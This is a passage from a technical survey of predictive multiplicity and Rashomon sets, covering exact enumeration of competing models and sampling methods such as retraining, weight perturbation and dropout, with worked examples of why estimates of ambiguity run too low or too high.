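The same caution applies if the metric is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A developer can discard refitted models whose AUC is too low, but because the refitting minimised log loss, it may have missed a model that moves the person's score just as far with a better AUC.

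The viable prediction range for a single value of ε can be computed more directly. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, defined "tethered hacking intervals", which run from the lowest to the highest value of a statistic among all models whose loss is below a limit. ("Hacking" here means an honest researcher's choices.) If the statistic is one person's prediction, the interval is that person's viable prediction range. To find its ends, they minimise and maximise the prediction within a limit on the loss, whereas Watson-Daniels and colleagues minimise the loss within a limit on the prediction. With a convex loss and a linear model, solving these two problems for each person gives the exact ends without a grid.

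Coker and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that penalises points on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. With a tolerance of 5% of the loss, one new point's scaled distance from the boundary ranged from about 0.4 to 1.6, so every competing model put it in the positive class. They also found people whose official COMPAS score lay outside the interval. This shows that no model within the loss limit agreed with the official score, which a sample of models could not have established.

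To compute discrepancy for scores, Watson-Daniels and colleagues give each person a 0-or-1 variable that indicates whether their score changes by at least δ, and maximise the sum. The limit on log loss is curved, which makes this a mixed-integer non-linear program. They solve it by outer approximation, which replaces the curved limit with flat ones. The solver finds weights that meet all the other constraints and computes their true loss. If the loss is too high, the solver adds a linear constraint that rules those weights out, and continues. Because log loss is convex, a flat surface that touches it at one point lies below it everywhere else, so these constraints never remove a competing model. The result is exact for log loss and a lower bound for metrics such as AUC.

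Ambiguity and discrepancy can differ widely. For a medical dataset on apnea, with ε = 1% and δ = 20%, ambiguity was 95.8% and discrepancy was 1.2%. Almost everyone's score could change by 20 points under some competing model, but no single model changed more than 1.2% of the scores by that much.

### The ridge regression ellipsoid

Ridge regression predicts a number, such as the amount a borrower will fail to repay, and adds a penalty for large weights to the squared error:

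L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

X has one row of features per person, y holds the outcomes, w the weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Let A = XᵀX + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The best weights are w\* = A⁻¹Xᵀy. The loss is quadratic and its slope at w\* is zero, so

L(w) = L(w\*) + (w − w\*)ᵀA(w − w\*)

The competing models are therefore exactly those with (w − w\*)ᵀA(w − w\*) ≤ ε. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that these models form an ellipsoid centred on w\*.

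The range of predictions for a person with features x follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If u = w − w\* is the change in the weights, then

(xᵀu)² ≤ (xᵀA⁻¹x)(uᵀAu) ≤ ε xᵀA⁻¹x

The two sides are equal when u points in the direction of A⁻¹x and reaches the surface of the ellipsoid. The lowest and highest predictions are therefore

x·w\* ± √(ε xᵀA⁻¹x)

If A = 100I, ‖x‖ = 1 and ε = 4, then xᵀA⁻¹x = .01 and the range is ±√.04, or ±0.2.

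The formula also explains why people with unusual features have wide ranges. Suppose there are two features and the diagonal entries of A are 100 and 4, with the second entry smaller because the second feature varies little in the data. A person with x = (1, 0) still has a range of ±0.2, but a person with x = (0, 1) has a range of ±1.

In this formula, ε is a tolerance on the total loss, not the average loss. With data on 100 people, ε = 4 allows an average of 0.04 per person.

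A suitable choice of ε can turn a viable prediction range, which normally has no coverage probability, into a confidence interval. Coker and colleagues show that their intervals match a standard type of confidence interval if the loss comes from a likelihood and the limit on the loss is set accordingly. For unpenalized linear regression with normal noise of variance σ², the 95% interval for a person's expected outcome corresponds to ε = 3.84σ². With σ = 1, the ±0.2 above is almost exactly that interval. The coverage depends on the linear model being correct.

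If decisions depend on a prediction threshold, the ranges give ambiguity but not discrepancy. Score variance can be calculated directly if every weight vector in the ellipsoid is equally likely. The standard deviation is then half the width of the range divided by √(d + 2), where d is the number of weights. For 20 weights and a range of ±0.2, it is about .04. With many features, a typical competing model's prediction is much closer to the best model's than the extremes of the range are.

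Ellipsoids can also approximate the Rashomon sets of more flexible models. An additive model gives each feature its own curve, often a series of steps, and adds up the curves' heights at the feature values. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, studied such models with a logistic loss. If the positions of the steps are fixed, the Rashomon set is convex but not exactly an ellipsoid. Their method starts from the ellipsoid that matches the loss's curvature at its minimum, then enlarges and reshapes it by gradient descent, with a heavy penalty when points drawn at random from the ellipsoid fall outside the true set. This took 300 to 1,100 seconds on datasets about recidivism, credit and intensive care. If some neighbouring steps are merged, the new ellipsoid is a slice of the old one and can be computed in less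 than a thousandth of a second.

The range formula works for any ellipsoid, and the logistic function then converts the ends of the range into scores. For additive models the result is only approximate. An ellipsoid entirely inside the true Rashomon set would give ranges that are too narrow, but a few points of the ellipsoid used may lie outside the set, so the ranges are not guaranteed to be lower bounds on the true widths.

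### Listing every good decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a person, ending in leaves that each give a decision. With 20 yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees. In *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) nevertheless produced complete lists of the good ones with an algorithm called TreeFARMS.

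A tree's objective is its error rate plus a penalty λ for each leaf, and the tree qualifies for the Rashomon set if its objective is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest objective. This ε is a proportion, unlike the margin used for linear classifiers. Suppose λ = .01 and the best tree has four leaves and an error rate of 31%, so its objective is .35. With ε = .10 the limit is .385, so a tree with seven leaves qualifies only if its error rate is at most 31.5%.

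TreeFARMS avoids most of the search by ruling out partly grown trees. If a tree already has five leaves, and those that won't be split further misclassify 34% of everyone in the data, its objective will be at least .39 however the rest of the tree grows. None of its extensions can be in the Rashomon set, so the algorithm discards them all at once. People with identical features but different outcomes tighten the bound, because every tree must misclassify some of them.

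On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, TreeFARMS found about 100 million trees in 46 seconds. It saves memory by storing shared branches once and grouping subtrees with the same objective. With a full list, a researcher can compute any of the measures exactly, including averages that weight every tree equally. But on the COMPAS data, a leaf penalty of .005 and a tolerance of 15% gave 10¹² trees, too many to hold in memory as a list. TreeFARMS can then draw trees uniformly from its compact representation.

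Later algorithms have made enumeration faster and more flexible. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that generates trees in order from the best objective to the worst. If the search stops early, the trees found so far are still a complete Rashomon set for a smaller tolerance, except that trees tied with the last one may be missing. PRAXIS, an algorithm introduced in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), doesn't guarantee a complete set, but it usually recovers almost all of the trees with orders of magnitude less time and memory.

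All three algorithms require yes-or-no features, so a researcher has to replace a feature like income with a few questions such as "is income above 30,000?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction with the first exact enumeration that uses the order of continuous values. Suppose the best tree that starts by splitting at an income of 30,000 has a loss of 85, counted as misclassified people plus leaf penalties, and the limit is 75. Moving the cut-off past eight people can correct at most eight mistakes, so the loss would still be at least 77 and the algorithm can skip the new cut-off. Moving it past 12 people could lower the loss to 73, so this test can't rule out that cut-off.

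On a bike-sharing dataset with 279 possible cut-offs, exact ArborEnum took 23 minutes, SORTeD took 24 hours, and TreeFARMS did not finish within 100 hours and 128 GB of memory. Heile and colleagues also found that using only a few coarse cut-offs can miss both trees and conflicting predictions. As they added cut-offs, the number of people with conflicting predictions kept rising after most of the important features had appeared. Ambiguity computed from a complete list of trees may therefore be exact for the simplified features but too low for the original ones.

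### Limits of exact computation

Run time is still an obstacle. On census income data with about 27,000 possible cut-offs, exact ArborEnum took 39 hours on average for trees with at most five successive splits. An approximate version took about five minutes. Across 20 datasets and three leaf penalties, the approximate version recovered on average at least 94.5% of the trees found by the best method that finished.

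The methods also work for only a few kinds of model. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* describes exhaustive search as infeasible for large hypothesis classes such as neural networks. Even for simple classes, an exact ambiguity of zero shows only that no model of that type changes a decision.

Finally, the results are exact only for one dataset and one metric. Xin and colleagues prove a partial remedy for trees. Suppose someone removes a share k of the people from the data. Every tree within ε′ of the best on the remaining data is then in the original Rashomon set, provided that

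ε ≥ ε′ + (2 + ε′)k / (best objective on the full data)

If the best objective is .35, a list with a tolerance of 11% includes every tree that would be within 5% of the best after removing any 1% of people from the data. A similar theorem gives the tolerance needed for a list based on the error rate to include every tree with near-optimal balanced accuracy.

Researchers do not always use exact methods, even when they are available. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that complete Rashomon sets are available for sparse trees and linear models. For their experiments, they instead ran several learning algorithms and collected the good models, a mixture that none of the exact methods covers.

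## Ways of generating a sample of competing models

For neural networks, boosted trees and most other flexible models, nobody can list the Rashomon set, so researchers work with a sample of it. Most choose a baseline and a tolerance ε, produce many candidate models, and measure every candidate's loss on the same data. They then discard the candidates whose loss is more than ε above the baseline's and compute the measures over the rest. Samplers differ in how they produce the candidates, which determines how much computation they need and which part of the Rashomon set the sample can reach.

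Failing to discard the candidates that aren't competing models can greatly inflate estimates of multiplicity. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* computed score variance on a credit approval dataset with and without discarding them. In one setting, the 80th percentile of the variance was .0021 over all the candidates and .0001 over the competing models alone.

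The data used to measure loss also matters. Hsu and Calmon measure it on a test set. *Data as a Lever* (2025) selects models by their loss on the training data and then counts conflicting predictions on test data. Training loss can be a poor filter for large networks, which may fit their training data almost perfectly. One image classifier in the dropout study correctly classified 99.96% of its training images but only 59.5% of new ones.

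Fixing the baseline before sampling is safest. Hsu and Calmon's version uses the lowest loss among the candidates as the reference, so a new candidate can lower the limit for all the others. Suppose the lender selects models by log loss with ε = .12 and has found only g0, g1 and g2, whose losses are .42, .52 and .51. All three qualify, and ambiguity is 4/6. If the lender then finds g3, with a loss of .36, the limit falls from .54 to .48. Only g0 and g3 still qualify, and they agree on every decision, so ambiguity falls to zero.

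### Retraining

The simplest way to generate competing models is to repeat the training with a different random seed, order of the training cases, bootstrap sample of the data, or set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a tree). Retraining works with any type of model and produces models that a developer could plausibly have deployed. In one case study, Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 small neural networks on the COMPAS data with different seeds. The lowest loss was .680, and they kept the networks with a loss below .685.

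A sample can contain only models that the chosen variations produce. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which half the points lie in a region where both classes are equally likely. Since those points are unpredictable, the models in a good sample should split evenly on them. In every version of the experiment, the researchers varied the depth, splitting rule and seed of decision trees. When all trees were trained on the same 8,000 points, even 10,000 trees made much the same predictions in the unpredictable region, so the sample greatly understated the conflict between models. When the trees were trained on bootstrap samples of 800 points, 200 were enough for a good approximation.

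The same experiment shows how a baseline can benefit from luck. No model can average more than about 75% accuracy on such data, since half the labels are random, but the best tree reached 78.2% on the 2,000 test points. Trying more candidates makes such a lucky result more likely, and a lucky result raises the accuracy that other models need to qualify. The effect was probably small here because the tolerance was ten percentage points, but at a tolerance of one point it could exclude nearly every good model.

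Frohnapfel and colleagues found a similar pattern in US census data on employment, with 253 trees per method. Reusing the same training data gave the lowest ambiguity, and leaving out one of the 13 features at random also did poorly. Bootstrap samples and small amounts of noise in the features did about as well as drawing new data for each tree. With bootstrapping, the trees split almost evenly on more people than they did with new data, perhaps because each bootstrap sample was smaller and so produced more variable trees.

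For small decision trees, a sample of retrained models can be checked against a complete list of competing models. On the COMPAS data, 500 retrained trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, close to the 52% for the full list. The two agreed less consistently on the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeded a chosen level, which the sample overstated on two datasets and tended to understate on a third. Frohnapfel and colleagues explain that the full list counts every tree equally, whereas retraining mostly produces trees that would occur in practice. Retraining is therefore the natural way to sample models for estimating score variance and pairwise disagreement, provided that researchers report what they varied.

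### Weight perturbation

Retraining produces a model that gives a particular person an unusual score only by chance. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Hsu and Calmon used to estimate Rashomon capacity, searches for such models directly. It starts from a trained baseline and changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly raises one person's score for one class. It measures the loss after each step and stops when the loss exceeds the limit.

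Suppose the lender's baseline is a neural network with a loss of .420, ε is .010 and E's score is .30. Three steps of the search raise the score to .36, .41 and .47, while the loss rises to .422, .427 and .433. The third loss exceeds the limit of .430, so .41 is the highest score found. A second search from the original weights lowers E's score. With two classes, the results of the two searches approximate the ends of the viable prediction range, which also determine E's Rashomon capacity.

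Covering a whole dataset requires one search per person per class. A census test set of 7,541 people with two classes would need 15,082 searches. Averages over the resulting models also have little meaning, because each model was chosen for an extreme score.

Even so, the search can stop well short of the true extremes, because the steps ignore how much each change in the weights adds to the loss. In the earlier ridge regression example with two features, the diagonal entries of A are 100 and 4, and ε = 4. For a person with x = (1, 1), gradient steps change both weights equally and reach the tolerance after moving the prediction by 0.39. Changing mainly the second weight, which adds much less to the loss, would move the prediction by 1.02 within the same tolerance. For logistic regression, Hsu and Calmon describe a version that adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss, which should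 largely avoid this problem.

Their general algorithm needs three corrections as printed. It steps in the direction that lowers the chosen class's score, so the sign should be reversed. It does not restore the original weights before the next search, but each search should start from the baseline. It also records the score after the step that exceeds the tolerance, when it should keep the last model within it.

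Hsu and Calmon compared perturbation with retraining on census income data, COMPAS data and a survey of US high-school students. For retraining, they trained 100 networks with different seeds on each of five random splits of the data. They also ran a smaller comparison on images. Perturbation gave higher capacities than retraining among the 1% and the 5% of cases with the highest values.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because the two methods used different baselines and test sets. The test sets for retraining contained 30% of each tabular dataset, while those for perturbation contained 5% or 10%. On the high-school data, the perturbed baselines classified about 70% of students correctly and the retrained networks about 62%. Hsu and Calmon also stopped each perturbation search once the score passed .9. This put perturbation at a disadvantage because it limits the two-class capacity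 to about 1.44 for anyone whose baseline score is between .10 and .90.

Two other methods found very little multiplicity. One trained a new network after changing a single person's recorded outcome, to try to make the network learn the wrong answer for that person. But one case hardly affects the average loss, so the networks mostly did not fit the changed outcome. The other method changed every weight by the same small amount, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. Even steps of 0.0001 raised the loss so much that most of the resulting models no longer qualified as competing models.

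### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout is normally used during training, but the dropout study applies it to a network that is already trained. The sampler multiplies each trained weight wᵢ by a random number Zᵢ, and every new set of random numbers gives a new model without further training. In Bernoulli dropout, Zᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. In Gaussian dropout, Zᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α.

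If the noise is small, the new models are likely to stay within the tolerance. The argument is simplest for ridge regression when the features are scaled so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. The loss then rises by

(1 + λ) Σᵢ (Zᵢ − 1)² wᵢ²

With Gaussian dropout, the average value of (Zᵢ − 1)² is α, so the average rise is (1 + λ)α‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε (Markov's inequality). Therefore

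P(model is within ε) ≥ 1 − (1 + λ)α‖w‖²/ε

For Bernoulli dropout, p replaces α. If λ = 1, ‖w‖² = 5 and ε = 1, at least 90% of models qualify at α = .01, but the lower bound falls to zero at α = .1.

The study extends the result to neural networks, but that bound is too loose to use as a check. It contains the factor (mα + 1)^K − 1, where m is the width of the widest layer and K is the number of weight matrices. With m = 1,000, K = 2 and α = .1, this factor alone is 10,200, although the Brier score, which the bound is supposed to limit, can't exceed 2. The proof also assumes that the rise in squared error is never larger than the squared change in the output, which isn't always true. If the correct value is 0 and the output moves from 1 to 2, the squared error rises by 3 but the squared change is only 1. Anyone using dropout should therefore measure each model's loss.

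Multiplying the weights also limits which models the sampler can produce. A weight of zero stays at zero, and a small weight changes very little. In the ridge example, predictions for a person with x = (0, 1) have a range of ±1. If the second feature has a weight of zero in the best model, every dropout model makes the same prediction for that person, and the estimated range is zero.

### Estimates and run times on six datasets

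The dropout study compared the three samplers on three financial and three medical datasets from the public UCI repository. Every model was a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. The researchers drew 100 dropout models at each of 21 noise levels. They did not run perturbation on the two largest datasets because it would have taken too long.

The table gives the average time per model in seconds. The percentages are the shares of candidates that qualified at ε = .004, or at ε = .007 for the contraception data.

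| Dataset | Retraining, time | Retraining, qualified | Gaussian dropout, time | Gaussian dropout, qualified | Perturbation, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 19.35 | 81% | .0633 | 87% | not run |
| Bank marketing | 7.78 | 25% | .2200 | 88% | not run |
| Credit approval | .51 | 3% | .0019 | 72% | 10.18 |
| Dermatology | .11 | 2% | .0038 | 79% | 4.27 |
| Mammography | .31 | 38% | .0024 | 69% | 10.09 |
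| Contraception | .56 | 92% | .0071 | 66% | 21.09 |

Gaussian dropout was 29 to 306 times faster than retraining and more than 1,000 times faster than perturbation, not counting the time to train the baseline. The saving hardly matters on the smallest datasets, since retraining 100 networks on the dermatology dataset takes only 11 seconds. On the census income dataset, retraining 100 networks takes 32 minutes, while generating 100 dropout models takes about six seconds.

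Perturbation gave the highest estimates wherever it was run. Dropout mostly gave higher estimates than retraining at the same tolerance, and on the bank and mammography data retraining gave ambiguity estimates of almost zero. Higher estimates count as better in the study because a sampled set contains only part of the Rashomon set.

However, the retrained networks were at a disadvantage because the researchers stopped their training early to obtain models with a variety of losses. For the bank and dermatology datasets, they trained these networks for one to nine passes through the data, compared with 100 for the baselines. Many of the networks failed to qualify because they had not been trained for long enough. Others may have qualified with losses already close to the limit for the same reason, which left less room for real differences between models. The retraining also used the same data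 every time, the method that found the least conflict in Frohnapfel and colleagues' experiments. The results favour dropout over brief retraining with new seeds, but they don't show that dropout would beat full retraining on bootstrap samples.

A developer can make every dropout model qualify by setting the noise to zero, but the models are then all copies of the baseline. The high share of qualifying dropout models is therefore not an advantage in itself. A useful noise level makes the models differ as much as possible without too many of them exceeding the tolerance.

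### Large networks

Retraining did better than Gaussian dropout on two large image classifiers in the same study, giving higher estimates of predictive multiplicity, but it took much longer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each retrained network took 485 seconds and each dropout model about four. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they took 3,985 seconds and about one. Large networks have many separate solutions with similar losses, and a new training run can end at a different one, while dropout only samples models near the solution it starts from. With logistic regression, a much smaller hypothesis class, the two methods had covered similar sets of weights.

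The estimates can also depend on the starting network. The researchers applied the same dropout to five networks trained on census income data that differed only in their random starting weights, and the estimates varied noticeably. They suggest deploying the network with the lowest estimates. But the five networks share a hypothesis class and perform similarly, so their full Rashomon sets should be much alike. A low estimate may therefore mean only that dropout found little variation near that network.

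A compromise is to retrain a few networks and apply dropout to each. The dropout study tested this on CIFAR-10 with samples of 100 models. When all 100 models came from one trained network, the viable prediction range reached .5 for about 20% of images. When 20 models came from each of five networks, the range reached .5 for about 50% of images. At the reported speeds, the five-network sample would take about 47 minutes to produce, compared with 13.5 hours for 100 retrained networks.

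Dropout alone is useful when even a few training runs would take too much compute. A test on a pretrained system for finding people in photographs used only dropout because retraining and perturbation were too computationally demanding. The test kept dropout models whose average precision was within about one percentage point of the original's, and these disagreed about where the people were in 30% to 50% of cases. Dropout requires access to the weights, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can't use it.

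Dropout takes little compute, so very large samples are possible. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, studied copies of models that an attacker reconstructs from the original's outputs. They drew 5,000 dropout models around each copy at each of ten dropout rates, from .01 to .10. They kept all 5,000 models in each set, so the dropout rate takes the place of ε. For predicting income, ambiguity ranged from 20% to 74% at rates of .03 or less. These figures can't be compared with an ambiguity at a stated ε, because the same rate may raise the loss by different amounts in different networks.

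### Boosted trees and concept-based models

Gradient boosting builds a model in rounds. Each round adds a small model, usually a tree, trained to correct the errors left by the previous rounds. *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to get many models from little training. It trains several alternative trees in each round, then forms complete models by choosing one tree from every round. With three alternatives in each of ten rounds, 30 trees give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, models. Training the whole sequence three times would also require 30 trees but would give only three models.

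The losses also accumulate across rounds. If each tree may be ε worse than the best in its round, the tolerance for the complete model is Tε over T rounds, so a total of .01 over ten rounds allows only .001 per round. The 59,049 models are far from independent, since they are all built from the same 30 trees. Hsu and colleagues report that the method estimated multiplicity better than existing samplers on more than 20 datasets.

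If every combination of trees is within the tolerance, the viable prediction range can be found without evaluating them all. A boosted classifier adds up its trees' contributions on the log-odds scale, so a person's highest score comes from taking the tree with the largest contribution in each round, and the lowest from taking the tree with the smallest. In the example, 30 contributions per person are enough to find both ends of the range over all 59,049 models. If some combinations exceed the tolerance, this range may be too wide.

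Concept bottleneck models first predict features that people can understand, such as the colour of a bird's wing, then use them to choose a class. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues produce many such models in a single training run. The models share most of their weights, but each has a small set of its own. The training objective rewards models for relying on different concepts. The resulting models were more diverse than those from other methods and needed much less memory, but some may use different concepts to make the same predictions.

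### Choosing a few models to keep

A large sample takes a lot of storage, and running it on every new applicant takes a lot of computation. Hsu and Calmon's greedy selection, described earlier, can build a smaller sample from it by repeatedly adding the model that raises average Rashomon capacity most. Choosing ten of their 163 COMPAS models this way takes nine rounds and about 1,400 calculations of the average, but no further training.

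The selection happens after training, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed to generate the original sample. It also favours models with extreme scores, so score variance would probably be higher among the selected models than in the full sample. A lender who also wants average-case measures should compute them before discarding the other models.

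## Why sampled estimates tend to be too low

Most samplers miss some competing models, so a measure computed from a sampled set can differ from its true value over the full Rashomon set. For ambiguity, discrepancy, the viable prediction range and Rashomon capacity, the error normally goes in one direction, and the estimate is too low. The argument has two premises:

1. Every model in the sampled set belongs to the Rashomon set.
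2. Adding models to a set cannot lower the measure.

A sampled estimate can't exceed the true value if every sampled model belongs to the full Rashomon set and adding models never lowers the measure. The full set contains the sampled models plus any that the sampler missed, so its measure is at least as high. This assumes that both values use the same baseline, tolerance and people.

### Which measures cannot fall

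The second premise holds for all four worst-case measures. A person becomes ambiguous as soon as one competing model reverses their decision, and adding models cannot undo that. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that any single model reverses, so a new model can only raise that maximum or leave it unchanged. A new model's score for a person either falls within their existing range of scores or widens it. Rashomon capacity uses the weights on the models that spread the scores most, so a new model cannot lower it, because that model can be given a weight of zero.

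Suppose the lender's sampler finds g0, g1 and g3 but misses g2. Estimated ambiguity falls from 4/6 to 2/6, because only g2 reverses the decisions about B and D. B's estimated range shrinks from .40–.75 to .60–.75. The incomplete sample still gives the exact discrepancy, 2/6, because g1 alone reverses two decisions.

The premise fails for score variance and pairwise disagreement. If the sampler finds only g1 and g3, E's scores are .55 and .12. With equal weights, the variance of E's scores rises from .0235 to .0462 and pairwise disagreement from .375 to .5. If it finds only g0 and g3, the variance is .0081 and disagreement is zero. The sample-size corrections given earlier do not prevent these errors. They remove the average bias over many repeated samples, which is only 1% for 100 models, but not the error in a single sample.

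*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* is therefore wrong to state that "any estimation based on the empirical Rashomon set is an under-estimate". Hsu and Calmon made much the same claim two years earlier, but they count a quantity as a measure of multiplicity only if adding scores cannot lower it. The dropout study extends the claim to six measures, including two averages, score variance and pairwise disagreement. The claim is correct for the other four if "under-estimate" includes exact estimates.

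The mistake affects how the study compares samplers. The study treats higher estimates as better and cites higher score variance as evidence that dropout explores the Rashomon set more effectively than retraining. This reasoning is sound for the viable prediction range if every sampled model belongs to the Rashomon set. But a sampler can get a higher variance estimate just by favouring extreme models. For example, a sample containing only g1 and g3 would count as a better description of E than the complete set of four models.

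### Reversals that are rare

Even when both premises hold, an estimate can be too low for two different reasons. The first is that the sample is finite. Suppose a fraction q of the competing models that a sampler produces would reverse a certain person's decision. The chance that m independent draws all miss such a model is

(1 − q)^m

| Share of models that reverse the decision | Chance that 100 models miss it | Chance that 1,000 models miss it | Models needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
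|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | .003% | almost 0 | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | .004% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of models needed is 3 divided by q.

Sampling underestimates ambiguity more when more people have a small q. An extreme case is the earlier example, in which 1,000 models are each wrong about a different one of 1,000 people. For almost everyone, only one model in 1,000 reverses the baseline's decision. True ambiguity is 100%, but the estimate from a sample of 100 models would be about 10%. A single sampled model is enough to estimate discrepancy in this example, because every model other than the baseline changes exactly two decisions.

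Marx and colleagues raise the same concern about Bayesian methods, which assign each model a probability given the data. A researcher can draw models from that distribution and count the conflicting predictions, but the sample will miss some competing models, so the count may be too low.

### Ranges in many dimensions

For the viable prediction range, the finite-sample gap grows quickly with the number of weights. If a sampler draws uniformly from the ridge regression ellipsoid with 100 weights, the ends of a person's range are about ten standard deviations from the middle, by the formula given earlier. The sampled predictions are roughly normal, so the highest of 100 is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. 100 models therefore cover only about a quarter of the true range.

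The same calculation for other sizes gives the average share of the range that a sample covers:

| Weights | 100 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | over 99% |
| 10 | 67% | 87% |
| 100 | 25% | 37% |

With 100 weights, even a million models would cover less than half of the range. A model gives someone an extreme prediction only if it differs from the best model in almost exactly the direction that most changes that person's prediction, and a random draw in 100 dimensions rarely does.

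These draws are made uniformly from the right set, but they still miss most of the range. Singh and Castillo mention a similar result about fairness, that a model drawn uniformly from the Rashomon set may be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in it. Searching for extremes, as weight perturbation does, is a better way to find them. Hsu and Calmon give this as a reason to avoid plain sampling, and they cite an earlier study whose sample contained 250,000 decision trees.

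### Models that a sampler never produces

The second reason for low estimates is that a sampler may have no chance of producing some competing models. If the lender's training procedure never produces g2, B and D will not appear ambiguous even after a million runs. Dropout has this limitation for any weight that is zero in the trained model, and so does retraining with new seeds when the training procedure always ends at the same solution.

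A developer can't tell from the sample alone whether a missing reversal is impossible for the sampler or just very rare. Drawing more models makes rare reversals more likely to turn up, but finding models the sampler can't produce requires a different sampler.

Marx and colleagues measured the combined gap on the COMPAS data for re-arrest of any kind. They trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different amounts of two standard penalties on the size of the weights. The competing models among these gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact values over all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the best were 44% and 17%.

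The two calculations used different baselines, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The exact baseline had the lowest possible training error, while the sampled baseline was the model with the lowest error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four fifths of the data and tests on the remaining fifth. This difference probably doesn't explain the sample's low ambiguity, because a baseline with a higher training error would, if anything, loosen the limit on training error and let more models qualify.

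Marx and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited range of their sample, which contained only models they could obtain by varying the two penalties. Those models lie on a two-dimensional surface, but a linear classifier on this dataset has a weight for each of 18 features. Training another 1,000 models at intermediate penalties would mostly have filled in the gaps between models they already had. They conclude that an informal search can detect multiplicity but should not be used to certify its absence.

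In this test, sampling underestimated ambiguity more than discrepancy. The sampled value was less than a quarter of the exact value for ambiguity and about two fifths for discrepancy. One likely reason is that estimating discrepancy requires finding only one very different model, while estimating ambiguity may require finding a different model for each person.

### When estimates are too high

The first premise fails if the sampled set includes models that are not in the Rashomon set. Even the estimate of a worst-case measure can then be too high.

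One cause is noise in the measured loss. Hsu and Calmon define the Rashomon set by average loss over the whole population, which a developer can only estimate. Suppose a model's true error rate is two percentage points above the baseline's, the tolerance is one point, and the two models disagree about 20% of people. With 1,000 test cases, the measured difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the model wrongly qualifies for the set about 24% of the time. With 10,000 cases, it qualifies about 1% of the time. There is no such noise if the set is instead defined by performance on a particular dataset and the developer uses that dataset.

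If the same model disagreed with the baseline about only 5% of people, its chance of wrongly qualifying with 1,000 cases would be about 8% instead of 24%. Two models that rarely disagree have similar errors on any test set, so their measured difference is less noisy. Among models equally far outside the tolerance, those that disagree most with the baseline are therefore the most likely to wrongly qualify, and they also raise ambiguity and discrepancy the most. Noise can also lower the estimates by excluding models that should qualify.

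Another cause is the use of a surrogate loss, which researchers minimise in place of the intended metric because it is easier to minimise. In the loan example, selecting models by log loss instead of the error rate can reduce estimated ambiguity to zero, as shown earlier, but it can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the lender refuses applicants at .58 instead of .50, and the intended metric is the error rate with ε = 0. Only g0 and g3 then qualify, and true ambiguity is zero. If the lender uses log loss with a tolerance of .10, all four models qualify and estimated ambiguity is 2/6.

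A third cause is failing to check the candidates' losses at all. In the dropout study, skipping this check on the credit approval data mentioned earlier raised the 80th percentile of score variance in all six settings, by factors ranging from about two to more than 100. Dropout methods designed to measure a model's general uncertainty usually include all the models regardless of loss, so their results are not estimates of predictive multiplicity.

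### Small but varied samples of trees

Frohnapfel and colleagues, who compared retrained decision trees with complete lists of competing trees as described earlier, found much smaller gaps than Marx and colleagues did. The sample's ambiguity was below the exact value on all three datasets, as expected, but on the COMPAS data, 500 trees gave about 92% of the ambiguity found with more than two million.

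Several features of the experiment probably helped. The researchers varied the depth, splitting rule and seed, and trained each tree on a bootstrap sample a fifth the size of the training data. These changes produce more varied models than changing the penalty does. The hypothesis class was also small, since a penalty of .01 per leaf favoured very simple trees and the best one had three leaves. The tolerance was looser too, at five percentage points of penalised accuracy compared with one point of error in the linear experiment. A looser tolerance admits models that differ more from the baseline, which can make reversals common enough for a small sample to find. The result is encouraging for small trees, but it doesn't show that 500 models are enough for a large neural network.

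Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend two measures that are less sensitive to rare models: the conflict ratio (the share of models that give the minority prediction for one person) and δ-ambiguity (the share of people whose conflict ratio is greater than δ). At δ = .10, a person counts only if more than a tenth of the models differ from the majority. A sample of 100 independent models would almost never miss such a person, because the chance that all 100 agree about them is below .003%. Samples tend to miss people for whom very few models differ from the majority, and δ-ambiguity excludes these people by definition.

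The conflict ratio is also easy to estimate because it is a proportion. For one person, its standard error is at most about .05 with 100 models and .022 with 500. But sampling error can still put people near the cutoff on the wrong side of it. If someone's true conflict ratio is .12, a sample of 100 models has about a one in three chance of giving an estimate of .10 or lower.

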